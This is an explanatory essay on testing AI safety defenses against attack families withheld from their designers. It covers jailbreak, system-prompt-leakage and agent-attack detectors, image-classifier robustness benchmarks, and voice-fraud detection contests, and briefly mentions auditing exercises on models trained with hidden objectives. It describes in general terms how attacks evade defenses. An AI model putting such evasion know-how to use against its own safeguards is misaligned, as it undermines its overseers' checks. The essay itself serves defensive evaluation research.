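# Testing AI safety defenses on attacks withheld from their designers

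## Why a defense cannot be tested on a failure nobody has thought of

Companies protect the AI systems they release with defenses. A defense is any training method, filter, detector or audit meant to prevent or catch harmful behavior. One common defense is a classifier that reads each request to a chatbot and blocks those that seek dangerous instructions. Another is extra training that teaches the chatbot to refuse such requests. Evaluators test a defense by running attacks against it and counting how many get past.

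Attacks that work by the same mechanism form an attack family. Translating a forbidden request into a rare language is one family, and splitting it into innocent-looking parts is another. A defense usually does well against families it was trained on, so evaluators often withhold a family from training, tuning and design and use it only for testing. Many papers call such a family "held-out".

A good score on a withheld family of attacks cannot directly show that a defense will catch failures nobody foresaw. No test can, because an evaluator can only run an attack that somebody has already thought of. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) met the same obstacle in *Auditing the Audit*, while studying bugs in the software that checks safety benchmarks. Planting bugs on purpose "presupposes you already know which faults to inject", so they instead recorded each bug as they ran into it, including one that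 they had introduced while repairing another. This method records real surprises, but only after they occur, and it does not measure how often they occur.

Thinking of more attacks does not solve the problem. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (2020), which generates artificial anomalies for testing detectors, notes that infinitely many types of anomaly are conceivable. Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of attacks on machine learning, ends on the same problem, that designers can model only the attacks they can already describe.

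### Three meanings of "unseen"

Researchers use "unseen", "unknown" and "unforeseen" for different conditions. An attack may be absent from the defense's training data, unknown to the defense's designers, or unknown to both the designers and the evaluator. Only the last is an unforeseen failure in the full sense. Evaluators can create the first condition by leaving data out of training, and the second by keeping an attack secret from the designers or waiting for new attacks to appear. They cannot create the third, because they have to know about an attack to run it.

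Absence from training is the weakest of these conditions, but paper titles sometimes call attacks "unknown" or "unforeseen" on that basis alone. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents a detector that needs no examples of particular attacks, but tests it on five that already had names. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training.) In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested image classifiers on 18 attack methods from a 2019 collection and on hidden triggers they had planted. The training used none of these attacks, but the designers could have read about all 18 beforehand.

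Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, set the stricter condition that the attack must be "unknown to the defense designer". Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, said that "unforeseen" had never been formally defined and gave a definition based on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. Under this definition, an adversary is unforeseen when it can do everything the attacker in training could do, and something more.

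### New messages and new tricks

Spam filters show why the family of attacks matters more than the individual attack. Suppose a filter learns from thousands of emails in which spammers misspell telltale words to evade it, and an evaluator then tests it on other emails from the same month. The filter may do very well on these new emails because they use the same trick as the ones it learned from.

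According to Biggio and Roli, spammers switched in 2005 to putting the message inside an attached picture. A filter that processes only text could not read it, and no amount of training on misspelled mail would have prepared the filter for this change. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images and with signatures of known spam pictures. Spammers then covered the pictures in random noise.

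The definition from Dai and colleagues separates the two kinds of novelty arithmetically. Call the attacks used in training the source and the attacks met later the target. The shortfall between the error measured in training and the error met later is then a sum:

total gap = (error on target − error on source) + (error on source − error on the training sample)

If the filter errs on 2% of its training sample, 5% of fresh misspelled spam and 60% of mail from spammers who can also send pictures, the total gap is 58 points. Only 3 of those points come from new messages, and the other 55 come from the spammers' ability to send pictures. Collecting more misspelled spam can reduce the 3 points but not the 55.

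Measured gaps can be nearly as large as the one in this invented example. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) studied detectors that decide whether an image belongs to the population a classifier trained on. They trained a detector to tell one image collection from a second, which it did almost perfectly. When they replaced the second collection with a third that the detector had not seen, average accuracy fell to 68%, where guessing would have given 50%. The pictures were ordinary and no attacker was involved, so the drop came purely from the change in the kind of image.

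Security researchers now often report two scores for a defense, one on kinds of attack included in its training and one on kinds withheld from it. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) does this for detectors of attacks on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating software. In the first test, every attack mechanism appears in both the training and the test data, and the paper describes the score as a measure of fit to the collection. In the second, each round removes one of seven attack families entirely from training. The paper calls the second score "the deployment-relevant number", which is fair as a comparison between the two, although all seven families come from an existing catalogue.

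Evaluators have to decide where one attack family ends and another begins, and to justify that decision. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors on twelve families, but three of them are the same persuasive rewording produced by different generators, so withholding one while training on the other two would be an easy test. In another of the twelve, the released examples share one underlying request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end, so the researchers built 850 examples with distinct requests. The choice of families also matters in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), which studies attempts to make a chatbot reveal its confidential instructions. It groups attacks into four families by the tool or paper they came from, and its detector caught 99.98% of attacks from withheld families with no false alarms. How much we can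 conclude from this result depends on how differently the attacks from those four sources work.

### How evaluators score a defense

Most detectors give each input a score, and the operator blocks every input that scores above a chosen threshold. Ten emails are enough to illustrate the usual measures of how well a detector works.

| | Scores from the filter |
|---|---|
| Five spam emails | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 |
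| Five legitimate emails | 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |

With the threshold at 0.45, one of the five spam emails gets through, so the attack success rate is 20%. The filter also blocks one legitimate email in five, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false positive rate to zero, but three of the five spam emails get through, so the attack success rate rises to 60%. Neither figure means much without the other, since a filter that blocks all mail has an attack success rate of zero. Even with a false positive rate of 2%, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day refuses 20,000 of them.

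The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of missed attacks equals the false positive rate, here 20%. AUC, also written AUROC, covers all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. The ten emails make 25 pairs of one spam and one legitimate message, and the spam scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 0.84. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

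Both summaries overstate how well a defense handles new attacks. The equal error rate on a withheld family depends on a threshold chosen using that family's scores, but an operator has to set the threshold before the new attack arrives. Averages across families also hide large differences between them. One older detector in the comparison from *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* had an average AUC of 0.55 over five attacks, but its AUC was 0.92 on one attack and 0.36, which is worse than chance, on another. All these measures describe only the attacks in the test. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) calls such scoring "a double-edged sword" because it assumes that future anomalies will resemble known ones.

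### Stand-ins for the unforeseen

Evaluators cannot hide an attack from themselves, so they hide it from the defense or from its designers. The simplest way is to withhold by kind, which means removing one family of attacks from the training data and testing the defense on that family. This imitates a new attack mechanism that the training data did not cover. The method requires few resources, and evaluators can repeat it with each family in turn, but the designers may know the withheld family well.

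Withholding attacks by date deals with that weakness. The designers freeze the defense on a set date, and the evaluator tests it on attacks that appeared later. This imitates what happens to a product after release. The designers really don't know about these attacks when they build the defense, though a recent attack may be a slight variation on an old one.

In a third approach, one team trains a harmful behavior into a model, and another team has to find it without being told what it is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares such models to mice in which medical researchers induce diseases to test treatments. *AuditBench* (2026) cites an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found the hidden objective, and adds that the test becomes trivial if the model simply confesses when questioned. These exercises imitate the investigation of a model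 with an unknown flaw, but imperfectly, because the team searching for the behavior usually has good reason to suspect that there is something to find.

Finally, the evaluator can give the finished defense to attackers and let them design attacks against it, as a motivated opponent would. This comes closest to testing the defense on a failure nobody has thought of, because nobody has yet devised the successful attack when the test begins. What the attackers find still depends on their skill, time and imagination.

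*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains why it matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. An attack procedure that takes no account of the defense produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples and learn to recognize them. If the attacker moves second and builds inputs around the particular defense, the defender has no fixed distribution to learn.

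### Attackers and accidents

The right stand-in for an unknown failure depends on whether somebody is looking for that failure. Suppose a spam filter passes one spam message in 10,000. If these failures are random, hardly anyone will notice, but a spammer who discovers the wording that gets through will send it to a million people.

Accidental failures can be sampled, provided that the samples come from ordinary use, so one can estimate how often unknown failures will occur without knowing what they are. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies an old idea of the statisticians Good and Turing to software. The estimate is the number of defects that appear exactly once in reports from a trial with real users, divided by the total number of reports. If 12 defects appear once among 1,000 reports, the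 estimated chance that the next user meets an undiscovered defect is 1.2%. Many one-off defects suggest that many others remain undiscovered. The estimate is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it reached or exceeded the true value in just 53% of runs.

The method works less well when accidents are rare. American drivers had 1.12 fatal injuries per 100 million miles in 2015, according to RAND testimony on autonomous vehicles, so a test fleet would have to drive enormous distances to show that it is safer. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there are a great many kinds of dangerous situation, each of them rare, finding enough of them by driving may cost more than anyone can pay.

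The estimate fails for a different reason when there is an attacker. It weights each defect by how often ordinary users run into it, but an attacker deliberately looks for defects that ordinary users would never meet. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. A deliberate search may find it in an afternoon. They argue that the evaluator therefore has to try to defeat the specific defense, and that if a serious attempt fails, this is also good evidence that the defense won't fail by accident.

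The two kinds of failure are related. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, present evidence that an image classifier's mistakes on maliciously altered pictures and on randomly corrupted ones have the same underlying cause. If so, work on one should help with the other, but that does not mean a low error rate under random noise can replace a search by an attacker.

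### How a withheld family is used up

Once a family of attacks is published, designers can learn from it, so it is no longer withheld. Kang and colleagues foresaw part of this problem and asked other researchers not to train on the six attacks behind their robustness score, so that the score would stay valid. Two years later, *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) used five of the attacks from that work as its "unseen" test, at strengths that Kang and colleagues had calibrated. The attacks were still absent from training, but the designers already knew about them.

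Designers can adapt to a published family of attacks without ever training on it. Suppose a team builds ten versions of a filter, each of which would catch half of the withheld attacks in the long run, and tests them all on the same 100 attack messages. If their errors are independent, the best version will typically catch about 58 by luck alone, and the team will publish that version. In practice, the team also learns which design choices work against this particular family and keeps them, which raises the score further. Other teams then copy the designs that scored well. After a few rounds, the family has shaped the defenses as surely as if it had been in the training data, and scores on it become less and less useful for predicting how well a defense will handle a new kind of attack.

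Evaluators can slow designers' tuning by keeping the attacks private and limiting how often a team sees its results. Each released score still gives designers something to tune to, so evaluators eventually need new families of attacks. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, a published family is a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender gains the advantage of moving second.

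## Image classifiers tested on distortions absent from training

ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for image classifiers that Kang and colleagues first released in 2019, includes the six attacks they asked other researchers not to train on. An image classifier is a program that names what a photograph shows. Small, carefully computed changes to a photograph of a black swan can make the classifier confidently report something else, even though a person still sees the swan. Most designers at the time tested a classifier on the same kind of change they had trained it against, whereas ImageNet-UA reserves other kinds for testing only.

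### How a classifier trains against an attack

The standard protection is adversarial training. For each batch of labeled photographs, the training program runs an attack on the current classifier, then adjusts the classifier to label the altered photographs correctly. Because the classifier has changed, the attack must start a new search on the next batch. In the 2019 experiments, most attacks searched for ten steps during training and 200 steps in the final test, so they were more thorough in the test than in training.

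The attacker's changes must be limited, because otherwise it could replace the swan with a toaster. A digital photograph is a list of numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An L-infinity limit caps the change to each number separately. Under a limit of 8, a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, and the attacker may alter every number in the picture. An L2 limit caps the overall change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Under an L2 limit of 2,400, the attacker can change all of them by about 6, or 88 of them by the full 255.

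ImageNet-UA reserves six other distortions for testing. The L1 attack limits the plain sum of the changes, and the elastic attack bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber. The JPEG attack alters the numbers in the compressed version of the picture and then decompresses it. Fog and snow add weather to the scene, and Gabor covers it with a striped, grainy texture. Kang and colleagues built the last four themselves. Each attack tailors its distortion to the classifier rather than applying it at random. The fog attack, for example, searches for the arrangement of fog that most confuses that classifier.

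### The UAR score

For each reserved attack, the benchmark gives a classifier a score called UAR, short for Unforeseen Attack Robustness:

UAR = 100 × (sum of the classifier's accuracy at six distortion sizes) / (sum of the accuracy at those sizes reached by training on that same attack)

A score near 100 means the classifier does about as well as it would if its designers had known the attack in advance. The mUAR is the mean score over the six reserved attacks.

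The division matters because some distortions are much harder to withstand than others, and nobody can tell beforehand whether "large" fog and "large" JPEG changes are equally difficult. At the largest size in the benchmark, a specialist classifier trained on fog itself reaches 64.7% accuracy against it, while one trained on JPEG changes reaches only 1.1% against those. A classifier with 1% accuracy therefore roughly matches the specialist on JPEG changes but falls far below the specialist on fog. If a classifier's accuracies at the six sizes were 80, 70, 50, 30, 10 and 0%, its total would be 240. Its UAR would be about 60 against the elastic attack, where the specialists' total is 402.3, and about 53 against fog, where their total is 449.6. The drawback is that a poorly trained specialist would raise every other classifier's score.

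Testing at several distortion sizes matters because the ranking of classifiers can depend on the size. If one classifier gets 80% right under small distortions and 10% under large ones, and another gets 65% and 40%, the first scores higher in a test with small distortions and the second scores higher in a test with large ones. Kang and colleagues found that testing too narrow a range of sizes could reverse conclusions in this way. They recommended the widest range at which people can still recognize the pictures, and they set the sizes by attacking classifiers that had already been trained against the attack. Undefended classifiers are unsuitable for setting the sizes because an attack fools them long before it reaches the maximum distortion allowed.

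### Stronger training against one attack

In the main experiment, a ResNet-50 was trained repeatedly on 100 categories of photographs, each time with a different L-infinity limit. Without adversarial training, the network's mUAR was 14.0.

| L-infinity limit in training | UAR on the L-infinity attack | mUAR on the six reserved attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
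| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The L-infinity score and mUAR both rose up to a limit of 4, where mUAR peaked at 42.3, but they diverged beyond 8. A designer who tested only on the L-infinity attack would choose a limit of 16 and believe that the classifier had become safer, although it had lost almost five points on the reserved attacks. At a limit of 32, nearly all the gain in mUAR over the weakest training had disappeared. This is surprising because a limit of 32 permits every change that a limit of 8 does, so the training attacker had only become more powerful.

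Strong L-infinity training also reduced the classifier's accuracy on unaltered photographs, from 79.8% at a limit of 8 to 70.8% at 32. Kang and colleagues concluded that this training had begun to fit its own kind of distortion at the expense of the others. The comparison with L2 training supports them. The classifier with the strongest L2 training was slightly less accurate on unaltered photographs, at 68.3%, but still had an mUAR of 50.5, so the drop in accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the L-infinity classifier's lower mUAR.

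The best L2-trained classifier reached an mUAR of 50.7, only about halfway to what knowing each attack in advance would have given. Its scores rose substantially on every reserved attack except fog, even on elastic, snow and Gabor, which look nothing like the changes in its training. Training on L-infinity and L2 changes together took twice the computing power and raised the mUAR only to 50.9. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits and uses no attacks, raised the score of another ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

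The same loss appears when designers train a defense on attacks one after another, since an update meant to stop a new attack can weaken protection against an old one. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, started with a classifier that classified 69.7% of small images correctly under an L2 attack. They then trained it briefly on StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels. Accuracy on StAdv rose from 2% to 54.5%, but accuracy on the L2 attack fell to 45.5%. When they next trained it on L-infinity changes alone, accuracy on StAdv dropped back to 11%.

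### When protection carries over

In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed a definition of "unforeseen" and described when protection against one attack limits the damage from another. They treat a threat model as a rule that assigns to each picture the set of altered versions an attacker can produce. The threat model defended against is the source (S), and the other is the target (T). The loss under a threat model is the average error when the attacker picks the worst version of each picture from its set.

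Let S be the set of changes the designer trained against, and T the set the real attacker can make. If T lies inside S, the attacker is foreseen, and the loss on T cannot exceed the loss on S. This limit holds, for example, when a classifier trained against L-infinity changes of up to 8 faces an attacker who can only make changes of up to 4. If T contains all of S and other changes too, the loss on T is at least the loss on S, and nothing yet limits how much higher it may be. Fog alone does not fit this second case, because the set of foggy pictures does not contain the set of L-infinity changes. The attacker must be able to use either fog or L-infinity changes.

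To get an upper limit, Dai and colleagues divide the classifier into two parts. One part turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and the other turns the features into a label. For each picture, take the two versions within the attacker's reach whose features lie farthest apart. The average of that distance over all pictures is the variation, V. If the features barely move, the attacker has little to work with, and the extra loss is limited:

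loss on T − loss on S ≤ ρ × σ × V(T)

Here σ limits how quickly the classifier's output can change as the features change, and ρ limits how quickly the loss can change as the output changes.

The designer cannot calculate V(T) without knowing the target. The argument therefore needs one more condition, that some function s converts variation on the known attack into a limit on variation under the unknown one:

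V(T) ≤ s(V(S))

The function must shrink to zero as its input does, and the inequality must hold for every feature extractor that training could produce. If such a function exists, a designer who reduces variation on the source also lowers the limit on the loss from the target, without having seen the target.

Such a function doesn't always exist. If training includes no attack, for example, S contains only the original picture, so V(S) is always zero even though V(T) can be large. Dai and colleagues proved that the function exists between attacks such as L-infinity and L2 for linear feature extractors (with a cap on how unevenly they stretch their inputs), but not for neural networks. Measurements on 315 saved classifiers for each training attack were consistent with a simple linear function, but covered only L-infinity and L2 changes. They don't show whether a suitable function links L-infinity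 changes to snow, and no one can check this for an attack that hasn't been described. Dai and colleagues also warn that the limits can be too loose to predict the actual loss.

Building on the theory, Dai and colleagues added a penalty for variation to adversarial training and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. A classifier with ordinary L2 training got 0.8% of pictures right when the attacker could choose between L2 changes and StAdv. With the penalty, it got 34.4% right, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. Adding the penalty to L-infinity training raised accuracy against the worst of several attacks from 2.5% to 12.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten percentage points.

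A similar penalty reduces the forgetting described above. In the 2025 experiments by Dai and colleagues, the classifier with the penalty lost about 8 points on the L2 attack after training on StAdv, compared with 24 for the one without it. That work also drops the requirement that the target contain the source. However, its limit on the difference between two attacks' losses still depends on how far each attack can push the classifier's outputs, which a defense's designer cannot measure for an unknown attack. Both penalties require a known attack, unlike some versions of latent adversarial training, which disturb a model's internal values directly.

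### The choice of reserved distortions

Kang and colleagues chose the "unforeseen" distortions themselves and invented most of them. A different team could have chosen six others and obtained different scores. Every such test depends on which distortions its designers choose, as Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *MultiRobustBench*, a later benchmark of the same type.

This objection does little to weaken the finding that stronger L-infinity training can reduce protection against other attacks. The classifier's UAR also fell on the L2 attack, which was not invented for this benchmark, from 72.0 at a limit of 8 to 41.9 at 32. A few legitimate attacks on which protection fails are enough to show that it does not carry over. But to treat a high mUAR as evidence of protection against future attacks, we would need some reason to think that fog, snow and the rest resemble what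 attackers will devise.

The enlarged version of the benchmark, published in September 2023 as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, partly answers the objection. It has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Kang and colleagues chose eight for scoring because they were diverse and worked on classifiers of all sizes. Designers may tune their defenses on the other eleven but may not use the scoring attacks at all. The scoring attacks are JPEG, elastic, snow, Gabor, and four new ones that overlay wood grain, imitate a glitching screen, cover the picture with colored polygons (the kaleidoscope attack), or make it blocky.

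The researchers also checked that people could still recognize the distorted pictures. People chose the right label for 91.2% of them, compared with 95.4% of the unaltered pictures. Their accuracy was lowest on the glitch attack, at 80.2%.

The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight attacks at a medium distortion size. Unlike the earlier score, mUAR, it is not divided by the accuracy of a model trained against each attack. Small and large distortions get separate scores. The test now uses the full ImageNet dataset instead of 100 categories, so UA2 and mUAR figures are not comparable.

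Even with eight attacks, some rankings depend on whether a single attack is included. Kang and colleagues recommend L2 training as a baseline because an L2-trained ResNet-50 averages 13.9 across the eight, against 10.0 for an L-infinity-trained one. That lead comes from the JPEG attack, on which the two models score 39.7% and 6.9%. Without it, they average 10.2 and 10.4. The JPEG attack may be close to what L2 training already covers, because the mathematical transform at the center of JPEG compression preserves L2 distances. An evaluator who regards JPEG and L2 attacks as one family would have to leave JPEG out.

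The ranking at the top of the table is equally sensitive to the choice of attacks. DINOv2, a large model first trained on unlabeled images, leads with 27.7, ahead of a vision transformer with L-infinity training at 25.8. But DINOv2 scores 46.2% on the kaleidoscope attack against the transformer's 8.1%, and without that attack the transformer leads by 28.3 to 25.1. The average is still useful for spotting large differences, such as the gap between either model and an ordinary ResNet-50, which scores 1.6. It can't show which of two models a few points apart is better, so designers should also publish the score on each attack.

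### How hard the attacker searches

These tests are difficult partly because the distortions are chosen to do the most harm. When Kang and colleagues applied the eight distortions at random instead, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified 55.2% of the pictures correctly, up from 1.6%, and the L2-trained one classified 43.2% correctly, up from 13.9%. Adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy on random distortions but raised it on those chosen by an attacker, so which classifier is better depends on whether the user is concerned about bad weather or an opponent.

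DINOv2's lead may also depend on how strong the attacker's search is. Under a standard L-infinity attack with a limit of 4, DINOv2 classified 15.3% of images correctly despite having no adversarial training. AutoAttack, a stronger search under the same limit, reduced this to zero, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight scoring attacks use the same basic search method as the weaker attack, so DINOv2's score of 27.7 may be partly due to a search that stopped too early, as happened with many earlier image defenses.

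A weak search can make a defense look stronger than it is on every withheld family of distortions, so testing on more families does not solve this problem.

### Averages and worst cases

The defenses look much weaker when an attacker can choose whichever distortion works best. MultiRobustBench tested 16 defended classifiers on CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Like UAR, its main score divides each accuracy by the accuracy a small network reaches after training on that attack. The highest average score was 67.76 out of 100. When each classifier was scored only on the attack it handled worst, the highest score was 3.30, from a different classifier, which used the variation penalty from 2022. Against its worst attack, every classifier did worse than random guessing.

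Dai and colleagues (2025) found similar results for twelve attacks, including the eight from the enlarged ImageNet-UA. A classifier trained only on L-infinity changes averaged 48.7% accuracy across the twelve, but it classified just 1.3% of pictures correctly under every attack. The best penalty they tried raised that share to 8.4%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 85.5% to 78.0%.

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, conclude from such results that no single model is likely to withstand every present and future type of attack, so designers should also plan how to repair a model quickly when a new type appears. Under their definition, a defense must show some resistance to the new attack at first, recover within a set time, and keep its protection against the old ones.

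The 2025 work updated a CIFAR-10 classifier as four attacks arrived one after another, which took 27 hours of training in total. Training a new classifier on all four attacks took 61 hours with the method that had the best worst-case result. The worst-case accuracies were close, at 34.9% for the updated classifier and 37.4% for the new one. On two other image collections, training from scratch did better. In further trials, the researchers also trained classifiers on the eight attacks that ImageNet-UA uses for scoring. This is a reasonable way to study repair, but the eight attacks are no longer a withheld test for those classifiers.

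## Voice-fraud detectors tested on unseen speech synthesizers

Banks and call centers can use speaker-verification software to identify customers by comparing the caller's voice with a stored sample. Fraudsters can fool this software with speech synthesis, which reads text in the customer's voice, or with voice conversion, which makes someone else's recorded speech sound like the customer's. A separate detector guards against both by scoring how likely each recording is to be genuine.

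The ASVspoof contests have compared voice-fraud detectors since 2015. Before then, researchers had usually tested their detectors on fake speech they had produced themselves, so they knew the attack beforehand (Wu, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2016, *ASVspoof*). The contests, unlike ImageNet-UA, divide the work: speech-synthesis researchers supply the attacks, the organizers withhold some of them, and other teams build the detectors.

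### Five known algorithms and five withheld ones

For the 2015 contest, researchers in speech synthesis and voice conversion contributed ten algorithms, numbered S1 to S10, to imitate 106 speakers. For training and tuning, entrants received genuine recordings, along with fakes made by S1 to S5. The final test contained 9,404 genuine recordings and 18,400 fakes from each of the ten algorithms, all unlabeled and in the voices of speakers absent from the training data.

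The organizers gave out S1 to S5 because these were easy to program or available as free software, so an unskilled fraudster could use them. The five withheld algorithms were generally more sophisticated, although S10 also came from a free toolkit, MaryTTS.

Of the sixteen teams that entered, twelve had an equal error rate below 1% on the known attacks, and eleven of those twelve also averaged below 1% on S6 to S9. S10 was far harder to detect. The best entry had an equal error rate of 8.49%, the next best 19.57%, and the worst 46.10%, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

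| Entry | S1–S5 (known) | S6–S9 | S10 | Average of S6–S10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.408% | 0.394% | 8.490% | 2.013% |
| System B | 0.008% | 0.009% | 19.571% | 3.922% |
| System D | 0.003% | 0.003% | 26.142% | 5.231% |
| System J | 0.025% | 0.033% | 40.708% | 8.168% |

The last column is the contest's average for unknown attacks, which gives each of the five algorithms the same weight. For System D the calculation is:

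(4 × 0.003 + 26.142) / 5 = 26.154 / 5 = 5.231

System D's error rate averaged about one in 20, but on any given attack it was either one in 33,000 or one in four. A bank that relied on the average would misjudge how often the system would err on a new kind of fake.

Scores on the known attacks also poorly predicted which detector would win the contest. System D had the lowest error on S1 to S5, and System A's was 136 times as high. System A still won because its error on S10 was a third of System D's.

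### One vocoder behind eight algorithms

Most synthesizers of the time first produced a numerical description of the speech, including its pitch and the strength of each frequency band, and then used a program called a vocoder to turn that description into sound. S1 to S4 used a vocoder named STRAIGHT, and S5 used a different one. S6 to S9 converted voices differently from the training algorithms, but all four also used STRAIGHT. A detector that had learned to recognize the traces STRAIGHT leaves could therefore catch S6 to S9 without having learned anything about voice conversion.

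S10 cuts recordings of the target speaker into short pieces, each running from one speech sound into the next, and joins the pieces to form new sentences. It uses no vocoder, so most of what the detector receives is genuine recorded speech.

The contest did not isolate the vocoder's effect, since S10 differed from the other algorithms in other ways too. Starting from text does not explain why S10 was hard to detect, because S3 and S4 also start from text, and detectors trained on them caught them easily. Wu and colleagues point to S10's joined waveforms as the distinguishing feature and recommend more varied vocoders for later contests. They also describe a study in which 100 English speakers listened to some of the recordings. Software beat the listeners on every attack except S10, so people were probably using cues that the detectors ignored.

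The 2015 contest withheld five named families of attack, S6 to S10, but only S10 differed from the training attacks in the mechanism that seems to have mattered to the detectors. Counting S6 to S9 as one family and S10 as another would raise System D's average from 5.231% to 13.07%. Because the average depends so heavily on how the evaluator groups the attacks, the score on each family and the worst of those scores are more useful.

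Some later detectors did much better on S10. One had an equal error rate of 1.065%, using a method that measures low frequencies more finely and follows rapid changes at high frequencies more closely. This showed that software can detect speech made by joining recordings, but S10 was public by then, so we can't tell how the detector would have done in the original contest. Another later detector made no errors on S1 to S9 but had a 27.79% error rate on S10.

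### New components and difficult attacks

The organizers of the 2019 contest compared attacks by their components, which looks like a good way to avoid the problem of 2015. *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021) sorts the test attacks into three groups. Known attacks also appeared in training. Varied attacks shared one of their two main components with a training attack, either the part that models the voice or the part that generates the waveform. In wholly unknown attacks, both components were new.

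The five leading entries did about as well on the wholly unknown attacks as on the known ones, and sometimes better, so unfamiliar components did not by themselves make an attack harder to detect. The hardest attack was a varied one, A17, which converts voices by modifying the waveform directly. Nautsch and colleagues suggest that the wholly unknown attacks may have left traces similar to those of the known ones, or that the varied attacks were peculiar in some way. Either way, the evaluators could not tell from a list of components which attacks would get through. That depends on the traces a detector relies on, which may not correspond to the synthesizer's components.

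Nautsch and colleagues also reported each entry's result on its worst attack. They scored the errors made by the detector and the speaker-verification software together on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The winning entry scored 0.0692 over all attacks and 0.4418 on A17. Most of that difference came from the speaker-verification software, whose errors meant that even a perfect detector would have scored 0.0627 overall and 0.4218 on A17. The winner was close to these limits on both, whereas the second-placed entry scored 0.7778 on A17. A worst-case score is therefore hard to interpret without the best achievable score on the same attack, which is also why UAR compares each image classifier with a specialist.

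### An old synthesizer in a new contest

The 2024 contest, ASVspoof 5, used different attacks at each stage. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) describes eight attacks for training, eight others for the development data on which entrants checked their detectors, and 16 more for the final test. The genuine speech came from about 2,000 volunteers who had read audiobooks at home, whereas earlier contests had mostly used about 100 speakers recorded in a studio.

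The people who supplied the development and test attacks could try them on stand-in detectors and adjust their synthesizers to fool those detectors. Seven of the 16 test attacks also passed fake speech through a filter computed to mislead a detector, the speaker-verification software, or both. One filter, built against a detector called AASIST, raised AASIST's equal error rate on a synthesizer's speech from 16% to 50%. It also raised the error of RawNet2, a detector it was not built against, from 23% to 58%. Nobody tuned the filtered recordings against the detectors that contest entrants submitted, so the entrants faced a static set of attacks.

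Although no attack appeared in more than one stage, many were closely related. All eight training attacks used a vocoder called HiFi-GAN, as did six of the nine unfiltered synthesizers in the final test. Two others used BigVGAN, which is based on HiFi-GAN. The ninth, A19, joined recorded pieces of speech using MaryTTS, the same toolkit used for S10 in 2015.

The results for 53 teams, reported in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), resembled those of nine years earlier. In the closed condition, where teams could train detectors only on the contest's own data, A19 was the hardest attack to detect for the better half of the entries. Two recent synthesizers that can imitate a voice from a short sample were the easiest.

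A19 was absent from the training data but should have been easy to anticipate, because MaryTTS had featured in the 2015 and 2019 contests and the development data included A12, a simpler program that also joins recorded pieces. The organizers' two baseline detectors had equal error rates of about 79% on A12 and 60–64% on A19. A rate above 50% means that a detector tends to rate fakes as more genuine than real speech. A plausible explanation is that the detectors, whose training fakes all came from vocoders, had learned to treat the absence of vocoder traces as a sign of real speech.

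The organizers ran software that estimates how natural a recording sounds to people. Its scores alone separated A12 from genuine speech with an error of 1.82%, but its error on A19 was 13%. Wang and colleagues suggest combining such estimates with ordinary detectors.

In the open condition, entrants could start from large models pretrained on huge collections of speech. The best equal error rate fell from 8.61% to 2.59%, and A19 became one of the easiest attacks to detect. The rules for outside data barred overlap with the test's speakers and recordings, but Wang and colleagues mention no ban on particular synthesizers, so an entrant could apparently have trained on MaryTTS speech from an earlier contest. The open results show that these detectors can catch A19, but they are weaker evidence that the detectors learned enough about genuine speech to recognize fakes from synthesizers absent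 from their training data.

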